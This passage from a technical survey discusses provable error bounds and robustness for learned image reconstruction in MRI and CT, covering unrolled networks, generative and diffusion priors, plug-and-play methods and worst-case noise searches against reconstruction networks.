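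They also fed AUTOMAP's distorted output into a 25-layer FIRENET as its starting image. The FIRENET removed the distortion, and the combined network remained stable in a new search for worst-case noise. This follows from the restart argument, in which each run shrinks the influence of the starting image by a constant factor, including the influence of anything useful that AUTOMAP learned. With enough added layers, the guarantee is essentially that of the FIRENET alone.

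A third comparison used 1,024 by 1,024 pixel images of ellipses with 15% sampling. A U-net, a common convolutional network, recovered a small line of text when trained without noise but was unstable. The same design trained with noise was stable but nearly erased the text. The FIRENET was stable and recovered the text. The comparison favours the FIRENET in one respect, because its sparsity model covers both text and ellipses, whereas the U-nets were trained only on ellipses.

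### What more learning buys and costs

FIRENETs and NESTANets show that a network can have a robust-recovery bound. Because they use no training examples, they do not explain why trained networks are often more accurate than classical methods. Their output approximates that of ℓ1-minimization, so their accuracy is similar. For an image far from the sparse class, their bound is as uninformative as the classical one.

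Chen and colleagues' test on natural images gives some idea of what learning can add. They measured 16-by-16-pixel patches with a Gaussian matrix and scored the reconstructions by peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of accuracy in decibels.

| Method | 20% sampling | 60% sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Total-variation minimization | 25.37 | 33.16 |
| LISTA | 28.17 | 35.99 |
| LISTA with coupled weights and support selection | 28.25 | 36.39 |

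Support selection exempts the largest entries from shrinkage, and Chen and colleagues prove that this can only improve their error bound. LISTA outperformed total-variation minimization by 2.8 decibels, so total variation's root-mean-square error was about 38% larger. Small patches put total variation at a disadvantage, because it cannot use edges that continue into neighbouring patches. The images were not exactly sparse, so the LISTA theorem did not apply to them.

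The table below compares the alternatives for networks with 16 layers, 250 measurements and 500 unknowns. "Tied" means that all layers share one learned matrix. The last row shows that a restriction motivated by theory need not reduce accuracy. The restriction only removes weights that could not converge, so the remaining weights still need a proof of convergence.

| Network | Learned numbers | Guarantee |
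|---|---|---|
| LISTA, all weights free | 6.0 million | Suitable weights exist |
| LISTA, coupled weights | 2.0 million | Suitable weights exist |
| LISTA, coupled and tied | 125,032 | Suitable weights exist |
| ALISTA | 32 | The computed matrix is suitable, the learned thresholds may not be |
| FIRENET or NESTANet | 0 | Holds for the constructed network if A has the null space property |

One could train ALISTA with the threshold condition as a constraint, so that the proof applies to every permitted set of weights. But at this size, the bound would cover only signals with at most 11 nonzero entries. Such a proof would be harder to get for the unrolled networks used for MRI, because each block adds a learned convolutional correction that does not correspond to shrinkage in a known basis.

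### Recent work on training with a bound

Neyra-Nesterenko and Adcock called it a significant open problem to combine unrolling with learning so that a network outperforms classical methods and remains stable. Later work has made progress mainly by weakening the guarantee. *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers* (2024) gives statistical guarantees for several networks, including LISTA and ALISTA, by treating the weights as random and using sample problems. The guarantees apply only to problems from the same distribution as the samples, so they do not cover an unusual signal or worst-case noise.

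*Deep Unfolding* (Shlezinger, Segarra and colleagues, 2025) surveys the convergence and generalization theory of unrolled networks. The LISTA results it covers are still about the existence of good parameters. It also describes a network unrolled from approximate message passing, another sparse recovery algorithm. This network has a guarantee after training, but only on the expected error. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) likewise cites the existence results of 2018 and 2019 as the theory behind LISTA's fast convergence.

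*Physics Matters in PnP* (2026) gives a recovery bound for individual signals, closer to the classical compressed sensing guarantees, when a neural denoiser replaces the shrinkage step. The bound relies on assumptions about the denoiser and the set of signals it represents, rather than on sparsity.

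## Error bounds for generative models and learned regularizers

The error bounds for FIRENETs and NESTANets rely on sparsity. Other methods learn the signal class from example images, or learn a penalty that stands in for it, and use the learned part within a classical procedure. Several of these methods have error bounds that closely resemble the classical bound, but each depends on an assumption about the learned part that nobody knows how to verify for real images.

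### The range of a generator as the signal class

Reconstruction with a generative model G searches for the list of numbers z whose image G(z) best fits the measurements y. The list has k entries, usually far fewer than the N pixels, and the search minimizes ‖AG(z) − y‖₂ by gradient descent. In *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017) proved an error bound for this search. Their signal class is the range of G, which is the set of all images G can produce.

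The difference of two s-sparse vectors is 2s-sparse, so the classical conditions on A only have to mention single sparse vectors. The difference of two knee images is not a knee image. Bora and colleagues therefore put their condition on pairs. A satisfies the set-restricted eigenvalue condition on a set S, with constants γ > 0 and δ ≥ 0, if

‖A(x₁ − x₂)‖₂ ≥ γ‖x₁ − x₂‖₂ − δ for all x₁ and x₂ in S.

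With δ = 0 and γ = 1/C, this is the condition that any map with a robust-recovery bound on S needs anyway. The proof that it is also sufficient takes a few lines. Let x̄ be the image in the range closest to the true signal x₀, and let x̂ be the output. Suppose the search stopped at a misfit at most ω above the minimum. Since x̄ was also a candidate,

‖A(x̂ − x̄)‖₂ ≤ 2‖Ax̄ − y‖₂ + ω.

A random Gaussian matrix is very unlikely to stretch the fixed vector x₀ − x̄ by more than a factor of 2, so ‖Ax̄ − y‖₂ is at most 2‖x₀ − x̄‖₂ + η. The eigenvalue condition and the triangle inequality then give

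‖x̂ − x₀‖₂ ≤ (4/γ + 1) · ‖x₀ − x̄‖₂ + (2η + ω + δ)/γ.

For γ = 0.8 and δ = 0, the factors are 6 for the representation error ‖x₀ − x̄‖₂, 2.5 for the noise and 1.25 for the incomplete optimization. The published theorem has 6, 3 and 2, respectively.

If G is a ReLU network with d layers, on the order of k·d·log N Gaussian measurements are enough for the condition to hold with δ = 0. The argument resembles the one for sparse vectors, but it counts the network's linear pieces instead of the choices of nonzero positions. A network of width w has at most w^(O(kd)) pieces, and m has to exceed the logarithm of this number by a constant factor. For a general G with Lipschitz constant L and inputs of length at most r, on the order of k·log(Lr/δ) measurements are enough, and the slack δ stays in the bound. Scarlett and colleagues describe matching lower bounds, which show that for some generators every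 method needs at least this many measurements, up to a constant factor.

One generator in the experiments used three layers to produce 784-pixel images of handwritten digits from 20 numbers. For this generator, k·d·log N is about 400, before multiplying by an unknown constant, but the method reconstructed digits from 100 measurements. Bora and colleagues report that the method needed five to ten times fewer measurements than the lasso for the same accuracy.

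The bound covers every noise vector of length at most η. For a signal outside the range, it is a for-each guarantee, because the factor of 2 in the proof holds for one fixed vector x₀ − x̄ but not for all such vectors at once. For signals in the range, this vector is zero, so a single matrix A works for all of them. With a complete search, the bound for these signals is a robust-recovery bound with C = 3 on a learned signal class.

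### Which terms of the bound one can check

After a scan, the user can compute the misfit ‖AG(z) − y‖₂ of the result, which is an upper bound on ω. If the signal is in the range of G (δ = 0), the error has a tighter bound of (misfit + η)/γ, whether or not the search found the best z. For γ = 0.8, a result that fits the data to within η therefore has an error of at most 2.5η.

The representation error is the difficult term. For example, suppose a generator with two inputs returns (z₁, z₂, 0). The three-column matrix A preserves all distances exactly on the generator's range, so γ = 1. If the true signal is (0, 0, 1), the noise-free data are (1, 1), and the search returns (1, 1, 0), which has an error of 1.73. This is consistent with the theorem, which permits an error of 5 because the nearest image in the range is at distance 1. However, the failure cannot be detected from the data, because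 the misfit is zero.

If a generator can approximate an image only to within 10% of its length, the published constants allow an error of 60%, even without noise. More measurements do not help, whereas sparse methods become exact as m grows. Scarlett and colleagues describe two remedies. One adds a sparse correction to G(z), and the other enlarges the range by also optimizing the values in the network's intermediate layers. For images with full scans, searching for the closest G(z) gives an upper limit on the representation error, but only for those images. One would expect the largest error in images of an injury that was absent from the training set.

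The eigenvalue condition has been proved for Gaussian matrices, but an MRI mask is not Gaussian. *A unified framework for learning with nonlinear model classes* (2023) extends the guarantee for Lipschitz generators to general linear measurements, and the number of measurements required depends on how the sampling scheme interacts with the range of G. Finding γ for a given mask and trained generator means minimizing the ratio ‖A(x₁ − x₂)‖₂/‖x₁ − x₂‖₂ over all pairs of distinct images in the range. Because this problem is non-convex, a numerical search can refute a claimed γ by finding a pair with a smaller ratio, but it cannot confirm that no such pair exists.

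### When gradient descent can find the minimum

Bora and colleagues observed that gradient descent worked well, without proving that it must. Hand and Voroninski (2018), in *Global Guarantees for Enforcing Deep Generative Priors by Empirical Risk*, proved a first result of this kind. Their generators are ReLU networks without bias terms,

G(z) = relu(W_d … relu(W₂ relu(W₁z)) …).

The weights are independent and Gaussian. A layer that follows one with n units must have at least c·n·log n units, for a constant c. A is also Gaussian, with m at least of order k·d times the logarithm of the product of all layer sizes.

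Suppose the true signal is G(z₀) and there is no noise. By the theorem, with high probability, the misfit has a downhill direction at every z outside two small balls, one around z₀ and the other around a negative multiple of z₀. Gradient descent can therefore get stuck only inside these balls. The second ball exists because random ReLU layers shrink the angle between inputs. Two opposite inputs start 180 degrees apart but are typically 90 degrees apart after the first layer and about 71 after the second, so a deep network maps −z₀ to a signal not very different from the true one.

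Scarlett and colleagues describe a later algorithm by Huang and coworkers that avoids the wrong ball by replacing z with −z whenever that lowers the misfit. For these generators, the algorithm converges from any starting point, with a final error proportional to the noise if the noise is small enough.

But a network with random weights does not generate images of knees, and nobody has shown that trained weights satisfy the deterministic conditions behind the proof. The requirement on layer sizes was also strict. The digit generator of Bora and colleagues has layers of 20, 500, 500 and 784 units. Since 500·log 500 is about 3,100, both layers that follow a 500-unit layer are too small, even for c = 1. Later work relaxed this requirement, and some layers can now be smaller than the one before, provided that all of them are large compared with k. The main assumption is still that the weights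 are random.

### Posterior sampling

Some generative models, such as invertible networks (where k = N), can produce any image, so a condition on their range excludes no image. These models learn which images are probable. *Posterior sampling* uses this by drawing the reconstruction at random from the distribution of images given the measurements y.

No method can beat posterior sampling by more than a factor of two in the error and in the failure probability. Suppose some other method, however slow, gets within distance r of the true signal with probability 1 − p. Given y, the true signal and the posterior sample are independent draws from the same distribution. Both therefore lie within r of the other method's output with probability at least 1 − 2p, in which case they are at most 2r apart.

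*Instance-Optimal Compressed Sensing via Posterior Sampling* (Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2021) derives how many measurements posterior sampling needs. It replaces the number of sparse patterns with an approximate covering number, which is the smallest number K of balls of a given radius that together contain 99% of the probability. If the radius is at least the typical length of the noise, on the order of log K Gaussian measurements give an error of at most a constant times the radius, with probability 97%.

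Suppose the signals lie in two small balls far apart. Posterior sampling picks the wrong ball only if the measurements from the two balls are similar, and for a Gaussian matrix the overlap between them falls exponentially with m. With K balls, the number of wrong balls it could pick grows with K, so m has to grow like log K. In one of the paper's examples, the i-th coordinate of the signal has standard deviation 1/i. The signals fill the whole space, but log K is only about 1 divided by the square of the balls' radius, so halving the error takes four times as many measurements.

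They also proved, in terms of the same quantity, that any method that succeeds with 99% probability needs nearly as many measurements, up to constants and a logarithmic factor. This lower limit holds for each distribution separately, which is why the title includes "instance-optimal". For ℓ1-minimization, the term meant that the bound adapted to each signal. Here the 97% is an average over signals, measurement matrices, random noise and the sampler's own randomness, so the method may fail every time on a few signals.

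The theorem allows the learned distribution to differ from the true one, as long as their Wasserstein distance is at most the noise level. This distance is the smallest average amount by which images from one distribution must be moved to obtain the other. Suppose the noise has length 0.01 and 1% of patients have a lesion of length 1. A model that is perfect except that it never produces the lesion is then at distance 0.01 from the true distribution, so it meets the condition. The guarantee still holds, because missing the lesion in every patient who has it adds only one percentage point to the failure rate. For real images, the condition is impractical to check, because estimating a Wasserstein distance from examples generally takes a number of examples that grows exponentially with the dimension of the data.

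### Why sampling can be intractable

Jalal and colleagues assumed an exact posterior sample. Their experiments used Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly takes a small step towards more probable images and adds random noise. When it stops, the distribution of its samples may be far from the posterior.

Diffusion models learn the score, the gradient of the log density, for images with Gaussian noise added at many levels. With accurate scores, they can draw an unconditional image in polynomial time. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) proves that, if one-way functions exist, this guarantee does not extend to sampling an image given measurements. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, and much of cryptography depends on them.

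The construction uses "images" that consist of a random string s followed by f(s), which are easy to produce by drawing s and computing f(s). If the scanner measures only the second half, a sample from the posterior must contain a string that f maps to the measured value, so a fast sampler would give a fast way to invert f.

This version has a gap, because the scores at moderate noise levels might be infeasible to compute, and then no diffusion model of the distribution would exist. Gupta and colleagues therefore hide f(s) in the fine detail of the distribution, where each bit of f(s) determines which of two interleaved grids a random number lies on. At high noise levels, the grids blur into the same smooth distribution, so the score is simple. At low noise levels, only one s matters to the score. A network of polynomial size can then approximate all the scores, but any posterior sampler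 needs more than polynomial time, even if it only has to be accurate to within 0.1 with probability 0.9.

The obstacle here is computing time, since the measurements determine the image almost completely. In the work of Colbrook and colleagues on computing accurate networks, the obstacle was the algorithm's lack of information about A. Replacing sampling with another reconstruction method would not help, because any accurate reconstruction reveals s. A learned prior can thus make a recovery problem computationally infeasible even when it is solvable in principle, a difficulty that does not arise for ℓ1-minimization under the null space property.

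The theorem rules out a fast sampler with a guarantee for every prior, so any proof that a fast sampler works must assume something about the distribution. The theorem's hard case is a prior that encodes a cryptographic function, which no one expects of knee images.

### Priors for which sampling is fast

Xun, Gupta and Price (2025), in *Posterior Sampling by Combining Diffusion Models with Annealed Langevin Dynamics*, assume that the density is log-concave, at least locally. The logarithm of such a density is concave, so probable images form a single hill. In their most relevant result, the algorithm starts from a rough reconstruction, such as the lasso's, with an error of at most R. If the density is log-concave in a sufficiently large ball around most images, the algorithm runs in polynomial time and its error is at most twice the best that any method could achieve. The algorithm also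 solves the simplified cryptographic example, where a rough estimate of the image already identifies s.

The main weakness is the size of the ball, whose radius must exceed R by a factor polynomial in the number of pixels and other quantities. Even if the factor were only √N, it would be 320 for the knee images, and a rough reconstruction with a 10% error would require a ball 32 times as large as the image, which is hardly local. The scores must also satisfy a stricter accuracy condition than unconditional sampling needs, a limit on the average fourth power of their error.

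Lee, Xu and Chi (2026), in *Diffusion Models are Provably Efficient Priors for Sparse Recovery*, removed the rough reconstruction for one particular prior. Each entry of the signal is zero with probability 1 − s/N and otherwise a standard Gaussian number. This density is far from log-concave, because every choice of nonzero positions has its own hill. Their sampler computes

xⱼ₊₁ = xⱼ + hⱼ[score(xⱼ) + Aᵀ(y − Axⱼ)/(σ² + 2tⱼ)] + √(2hⱼ) · ξⱼ,

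where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each measurement, ξⱼ is fresh Gaussian noise, and the blurring level tⱼ falls from a large value to nearly zero. Apart from the added noise, this resembles a block of an unrolled network, with a gradient step on the misfit and a learned correction. At first the blurring merges the hills, and as tⱼ decreases the sampler settles near one of them.

They prove two theorems. One concerns a fixed s-sparse signal, which need not come from the prior. With high probability the error is at most a constant times

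σ(√s + log N),

if we treat the permitted failure probability as a constant. For signals whose squared length is of order s, the number of measurements is of order s times a power of log N. Because the bound relies on random noise, it has √s where a worst-case bound has √m, much like the earlier result for the Dantzig selector. The nonzero entries must stand out clearly from the noise, and σ must be at most about 1/s. The other theorem is about signals drawn from the prior itself. After one more denoising step, the sampler's output has nearly the exact posterior distribution, without these restrictions on the signal and the noise.

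The sampler runs in polynomial time, but the number of steps it requires is still very large, growing like N⁶/(m·s²·σ²). For the knee images, setting s to 1,000, the noise to its largest permitted value, the failure probability to 0.1 and all constants to 1 gives about 10³⁰ steps, before a further logarithmic factor. Lee and colleagues chose the sampler for simplicity rather than speed, and the theorem matters mainly because it shows that no exponential barrier exists for this prior.

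The theorems cover randomly chosen Fourier measurements of an image with few nonzero pixels. For images that are sparse in a wavelet basis, they would require the Fourier-to-wavelet matrix to have no large entries, but for Haar wavelets its largest entry is 1. The theorems also require the learned scores to have small error on the images that the sampler should visit on the way to the true signal, given its measurements. Training instead measures the error on typical images, so a model with a very low average score error can still be wrong near an unusual patient's image.

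*Provable diffusion-based posterior sampling for linear inverse problems via DDIM* (Jiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes no such assumption about the prior. Its sampler splits the image into the singular directions of A. In each measured direction, it relies on the data while their noise is below the current blurring level, and switches to the diffusion model once the blurring falls below that noise. In directions that A does not measure, it uses the diffusion model throughout. The paper proves that the output converges to the true posterior as the time steps shrink, provided the scores are exact. This guarantee is asymptotic, and the hardness result makes it unlikely that a polynomial number of steps is enough for every prior.

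### Plug-and-play methods

With a trained denoiser D, the basic plug-and-play iteration is

xₖ₊₁ = D(xₖ − t·Aᵀ(Axₖ − y)).

*Learned reconstruction methods with convergence guarantees* (Mukherjee, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes different meanings of "convergence" for such methods. The iterations may settle at a fixed point, which need not have any special meaning, or they may converge to the minimizer of a known objective. The reconstruction may also approach an exact solution as the noise vanishes, which is a property of the method rather than the iterations. Plug-and-play methods have the first or the second property, depending on the constraints on the denoiser.

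The simplest way to prove that plug-and-play iterations converge is to show that each one brings any two images closer together by a fixed factor. The gradient step leaves differences in the null space of A unchanged, so for undersampled data the denoiser D alone would have to bring images closer together. A denoiser that does this can leave at most one image unchanged, because two unchanged images would stay the same distance apart. The argument works better when A has no null space, as in mild deblurring. The gradient step then shrinks all differences, so D may enlarge them slightly without preventing convergence. Ernest Ryu and colleagues proved convergence results for plug-and-play methods in 2019.

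To limit the distance to the true image as well, one needs a condition that connects A with D. Jiaming Liu and colleagues used a restricted eigenvalue condition in 2021 to obtain recovery bounds, and a simple version of such an argument goes as follows. Suppose that A never lengthens a vector, t = 1, and D has Lipschitz constant ℓ. Suppose also that D leaves the true image x₀ unchanged, and that ‖A(x₁ − x₂)‖₂ ≥ γ‖x₁ − x₂‖₂ for any two outputs of D. After the first iteration the error h is a difference of two outputs, so

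‖h − AᵀAh‖₂² ≤ ‖h‖₂² − ‖Ah‖₂² ≤ (1 − γ²)‖h‖₂².

The noise adds at most η before D multiplies the total by at most ℓ. If q = ℓ√(1 − γ²) is below 1, the error eventually falls to

ℓη/(1 − q)

or arbitrarily close to it. For ℓ = 1.1 and γ = 0.6, q is 0.88 and the bound is 9.2η. This is a robust-recovery bound for all images that D leaves unchanged and for all noise.

In single-coil MRI, γ = 0.6 means that at least 36% of the squared length of any difference between two outputs lies in the measured frequencies. A denoiser violates this if it can output the same knee with and without a detail made up of skipped frequencies. The requirement also conflicts with a popular way of making denoisers well-behaved, limiting the Lipschitz constant of the part they remove, x − D(x). If that constant is below 1, the equation D(x) = v has a solution for every v, so D can output every image. The requirement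 can then hold only if A has a trivial null space.

### Learned convex regularizers

Instead of a denoiser, one can learn the penalty itself and compute the reconstruction as the minimizer of

½‖Ax − y‖₂² + λP(x).

Mukherjee and colleagues describe adversarial regularizers, in which the penalty P is trained to be small on true images and large on poor reconstructions. In their one-dimensional example of what can go wrong, the true signals are 1 and −1 with equal probability, the noisy data are spread evenly between −½ and ½, and A is the identity. The penalty that best meets the training criterion is P(x) = −|x|. The reconstruction is then y + λ for positive y and y − λ for negative y, so it jumps by 2λ when y changes sign.

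Convexity prevents such jumps. An input-convex network is built so that its output is a convex function of the input whatever the training data, and adding a small multiple of ‖x‖₂² makes it strongly convex. If P is strongly convex with constant κ, changing the data by a vector of length η changes the reconstruction by at most

‖A‖ · η/(λκ),

where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches a vector. With ‖A‖ = κ = 1 and λ = 0.1, the Lipschitz constant is at most 10. Unlike the constants in the previous paragraphs, this one is easy to compute for a trained model.

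Strong convexity gives stability but limits what P can express. In the one-dimensional example, any symmetric strongly convex penalty gives the reconstruction 0 for y = 0, which is stable but equals neither of the possible signals. Similarly, if two different images fit the data equally well and have the same penalty, their average has a lower penalty and so counts as more plausible than either. An image with a faint half-lesion is then preferred to both the image of a healthy knee and the image of a torn one.

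Like any Lipschitz constant, this one does not account for the error that remains when the data are perfect. If the noise and λ both tend to zero, with λ shrinking more slowly, the reconstruction converges to the image with the smallest P among all those that fit the clean data. An error bound then requires assuming that the true image is that minimizer, which cannot be checked without the true image.

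### Convergence as the noise vanishes

This last kind of result is called convergent regularization, and many learned methods have it. *Data-Consistent Learning of Inverse Problems* (Haltmeier and Hwang, 2026) defines it to mean that, for each signal x in a stated class, the largest error over all noise vectors of length at most η tends to zero as η does.

The definition covers worst-case noise but does not specify how fast the error must shrink as the noise decreases, and the rate may differ between signals. An error of 1/log(1/η) would satisfy the definition, even though reducing the noise η from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² would only halve the error, from 0.072 to 0.036. The learned convex regularizer has a milder version of this problem. With λ = √η and the other constants equal to 1, the bound on the effect of the noise is √η. That bound is 10 times the noise for η = 0.01 and 100 times for η = 0.0001,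 so no single constant C keeps it below Cη as the noise vanishes.

del Aguila Pla, Neumayer and Unser (2022), in *Stability of Image-Reconstruction Algorithms*, make the same distinction and call vanishing-noise criteria weaker than bounds with an explicit constant and exponent. For penalties of the form λ‖x‖ₚᵖ they prove bounds of the stronger kind. The change in the reconstruction is at most proportional to the change in the data for p between 1 and 2, with a constant that depends on the range of data considered. For p above 2 it is at most proportional to the power 1/(p − 1) of that change. These are classical penalties, though, and the bounds again concern stability and not accuracy. A scanner has a fixed noise level, so for a user the constant at that level matters more than the limit.

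### Null-space networks

Haltmeier and Hwang apply the definition to networks that change only what the data cannot see. A classical method first produces an image u. The network then adds a correction U(u), projected onto the null space of A:

f(u) = u + (I − A⁺A)U(u).

For single-coil MRI, the projection sets the measured frequencies of the correction to zero. The corrected image therefore fits the data exactly as well as u, whatever U has learned.

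Their main theorem states that if the classical method is a convergent regularization on some class, then the combination is one on the image of that class under f. The proof is one line. A signal x in the new class satisfies x = f(u₀), where u₀ is the classical solution for noise-free data, so

‖f(u) − x‖₂ ≤ L · ‖u − u₀‖₂,

with L the Lipschitz constant of f. The right side tends to zero because the classical method converges. For classical methods with a known rate, the learned method inherits the rate, for example an error of order √η for signals that satisfy a certain smoothness condition.

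In single-coil MRI, this becomes a robust-recovery bound. Zero-filling the data gives ‖u − u₀‖₂ ≤ η, so the error is at most L · η for every signal in the class and all noise. If U has Lipschitz constant 3, L is at most √10, about 3.2.

The main limitation of this guarantee is that the network itself defines the signal class. For each noise-free data vector, the class contains only the image that the network returns. In the three-column example with y = (1, 1), the classical solution with the smallest Euclidean norm is (1/3, 1/3, 2/3), and a network may add any multiple c of (1, 1, −1). A network with c = −1/3 returns (0, 0, 1), and one with c = 2/3 returns (1, 1, 0). The theorem holds for both networks. It also holds for a network with random weights, because the proof does not depend on training. For a signal outside the class, the bound must also include the network's error on noise-free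 data, which is the same unknown term as in the triangle inequality for any trained network.

Haltmeier and Hwang conclude that data-consistent learning offers the same theoretical guarantees as classical regularization. The guarantees do have the same form, but the classical ones cover a class of images that one can describe before seeing any data, whereas the learned ones cover the images that the network completes correctly. Haltmeier and Hwang acknowledge that false details consistent with the data are to some extent unavoidable.

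A small experiment compares such a network with an ordinary one. Both networks trained on 100 images of a striped square and refined a Tikhonov reconstruction of 64-by-64-pixel images with missing columns. The table gives the mean peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels over 20 test images.

| Method | Striped squares, as in training | Uniform grey squares |
|---|---|---|
| Tikhonov regularization | 15.5 | 23.7 |
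| Ordinary network | 19.2 | 19.8 |
| Null-space network | 15.9 | 27.3 |

On unfamiliar images, the ordinary network made the Tikhonov reconstruction about 4 decibels worse, while the null-space network improved it by almost as much. On familiar images, the null-space network gained only 0.4 decibels, partly because it cannot remove errors from the measured part of the image. Relaxed versions allow small changes to that part. The experiment used one type of artificial image for the familiar cases and one for the unfamiliar cases, so it illustrates the trade-off but does not show how large it would be for real scans.

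### Bounds and unverified premises

In the table, C stands for an unspecified constant.

| Method | Bound | Unverified premise for real images |
|---|---|---|
| Search in the range of a generator (Bora and colleagues) | 6 · representation error + 3η + 2ω, for all noise | The generator can nearly produce the true image, and the scanner's A satisfies the eigenvalue condition |
| Gradient descent on a generator (Hand and Voroninski) | No false minima outside two small balls, without noise | Trained weights behave like random ones |
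| Exact posterior sampling (Jalal and colleagues) | C times the covering radius, with 97% probability | The learned distribution is close to the true one, and the sampler is exact |
| Diffusion with a rough first estimate (Xun and colleagues) | Twice the best possible error, with high probability | The image density is log-concave in a large ball around most images |
| Diffusion with a sparse prior (Lee and colleagues) | C · σ(√s + log N), with high probability | The signal is exactly sparse, and the scores are accurate along the sampler's path |
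| Plug-and-play with an eigenvalue condition | ℓη/(1 − q), for all noise | The denoiser leaves the true image unchanged, and A separates its outputs |
| Strongly convex learned penalty | Noise moves the output by at most ‖A‖η/(λκ) | The true image has the smallest penalty among those that fit the data |
| Null-space network, single-coil MRI | L · η, for all noise | The network completes the true image correctly from noise-free data |

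## Searching for the worst-case noise

Nobody can verify the premises of these bounds for the networks in clinical use, so researchers mostly test robustness numerically. They take a signal x₀ that they know and search for the noise that damages its reconstruction most:

maximize ‖Rec(Ax₀ + e) − x₀‖₂ subject to ‖e‖₂ ≤ η.

The largest error the search finds is a lower bound on the worst-case error, because worse noise may exist. A certificate gives an upper bound. If noise of length 0.08 causes an error of 0.2, no robust-recovery bound for that map can have a constant below 0.2/0.08 = 2.5.

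### Gradient ascent on the error

Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights. The search keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient of the error with respect to the noise, which the same software can compute. In the version of Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023), in *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering*, each step is

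eⱼ₊₁ = P(eⱼ + 2.5 · (η/n) · gⱼ/‖gⱼ‖₂).

Here gⱼ is the gradient of the squared error at eⱼ, n is the number of steps, and P shortens any vector longer than η to length η. The steps total 2.5η in length, so the noise can reach the limit η and then move along it. This method is called projected gradient ascent.

A linear example shows why the gradient can find worst-case noise that random sampling misses. Suppose a linear map is exact on noise-free data but multiplies noise by 100 in one direction and by 1 in all others. The worst-case error for noise of length η is then 100η. With 17,178 measurements, random noise of that length typically causes an error of about 1.26η, because only about 1/131 of its length lies in the worst direction. The gradient weights each direction by the square of its factor, so even from a random starting vector, the first gradient points almost exactly in the worst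 direction.

Because networks are not linear, the search can get stuck at noise that is worse than any similar noise but far from the worst overall. Researchers therefore often repeat the search from several random starting points and keep the most damaging result. Genzel and colleagues used 200 starting points for short signals and six for images.

Repeating the search at several noise levels gives a curve of error against noise. A robust-recovery bound means the true worst-case curve stays below a straight line through the origin with slope C. For a network with error ε on noise-free data, the curve starts at ε instead of zero. The true curve cannot fall as η grows, because a larger limit still permits all the smaller noise vectors. A dip in a measured curve therefore means the search failed to find the worst-case noise at that level.

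### Six networks and three kinds of test

In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2020), Antun, Renna and colleagues tested six networks for MRI and computed tomography (CT). They searched for tiny worst-case perturbations, added small but clearly visible details to the images, and changed the number of measurements. The table gives their findings, with a dash where they report no result.

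| Network | Scan and sampling | Tiny perturbation | Added detail | More measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | Single-coil brain MRI, 60% | Severe distortion | Preserved | Not possible |
| DAGAN | Single-coil brain MRI, 20% | – | Badly blurred | Worse image |
| DeepMRI-net | Single-coil heart MRI, 33% | Severe distortion | Preserved | Better image |
| MRI-VN | 15-coil knee MRI, 15% | Misleading artifacts | Partly lost | No improvement |
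| Med 50 | CT of patients, 50 views | Clear artifacts | – | Worse image |
| Ell 50 | CT of ellipses, 50 views | – | Lost | Worse image |

The added details were card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT". Ell 50, which was trained only on ellipses, removed them completely. DeepMRI-net reproduced them even when sampling was reduced to 25%, although its training images contained no symbols or text. Yet DeepMRI-net was among the networks most sensitive to tiny perturbations. Antun and colleagues report that networks that were very stable in one of these two tests tended to be very unstable in the other.

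The third test matters because some scanners let the operator choose the sampling rate for each scan. Several of these networks got worse with more data, whereas a classical method improves, so a hospital might need a separately trained network for each sampling rate.

For DeepMRI-net, the search produced three perturbations of increasing size. The largest caused a failure that a doctor would recognize. The smallest was invisible in the image but caused artifacts that looked like anatomy. These artifacts remained when the researchers added random noise a quarter as large to the smallest perturbation, which fits the earlier argument that noise close to a damaging vector is also damaging.

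In each case, Antun and colleagues also gave the perturbed data to a classical method based on sparsity, which reconstructed the image well, so the data still contained the information needed for a good image. But the perturbation was designed for the network, so the comparison does not show how the classical method would perform against noise designed for that method. They concluded that deep learning typically yields unstable reconstruction methods.

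### Total variation under the same attack

For reference, Genzel and colleagues also ran the search against total-variation minimization, which has a proved bound. Their experiments covered five settings and more than 25 trained networks, and took over two years of GPU time in total.

| Signals | Measurements | N | m | Training signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise constant, one-dimensional | Gaussian | 256 | 100 | 200,000 |
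| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Gaussian | 784 | 300 | 60,000 |
| Images of ellipses | Fourier, 40 radial lines | 65,536 | 10,941 | 25,000 |
| Images of ellipses | Radon (CT), 60 views | 65,536 | 21,780 | 25,000 |
| fastMRI knees | Fourier, 50 radial lines | 102,400 | 17,178 | About 17,000 |

The simplest network was a U-net used for post-processing. The iterative network alternated a U-net with a gradient step on the misfit, eight times. Other networks used a denser design called Tiramisu, or also learned the initial mapping from measurements to image.

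Attacking total-variation minimization is harder because its output solves an optimization problem and has no explicit formula. Genzel and colleagues solved the problem with the iterative algorithm ADMM and unrolled it so that software could compute a gradient. Unrolling thousands of iterations would have needed too much memory, so they used fewer for the gradient and started them close to the solution.

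The next table gives average relative errors, in percent, for four of the settings at the highest noise level. Each cell lists the error without noise, with Gaussian noise and with the worst noise found. The noise level is a percentage of the length of the noise-free data.

| Setting | Noise level | Total variation | U-net | Iterative network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise constant | 6% | 0 / 9.7 / 17.2 | 2.5 / 7.7 / 18.3 | 0.5 / 5.3 / 16.4 |
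| Digits | 10% | 15.3 / 34.2 / 50.9 | 9.8 / 12.4 / 25.1 | 2.5 / 7.3 / 18.1 |
| Ellipses, Fourier | 8% | 0.4 / 5.5 / 20.7 | 2.9 / 3.7 / 20.4 | 1.5 / 2.5 / 19.0 |
| fastMRI knees | 2.5% | 8.4 / 8.7 / 13.0 | 8.2 / 8.3 / 9.8 | 7.1 / 7.2 / 9.2 |

The iterative network had the smallest worst-case error in every row. The differences are small on piecewise constant signals and ellipses, which suit total variation best. On these signals, total variation has the smallest error at the lowest noise levels because it recovers them almost exactly from clean data. With worst-case noise of 0.5% on the ellipses, total variation's error was 2.5%, compared with 2.8% for the iterative network and 4.3% for the U-net. The networks have the clearest advantage on digits and knees, whose pixel differences are only approximately sparse.

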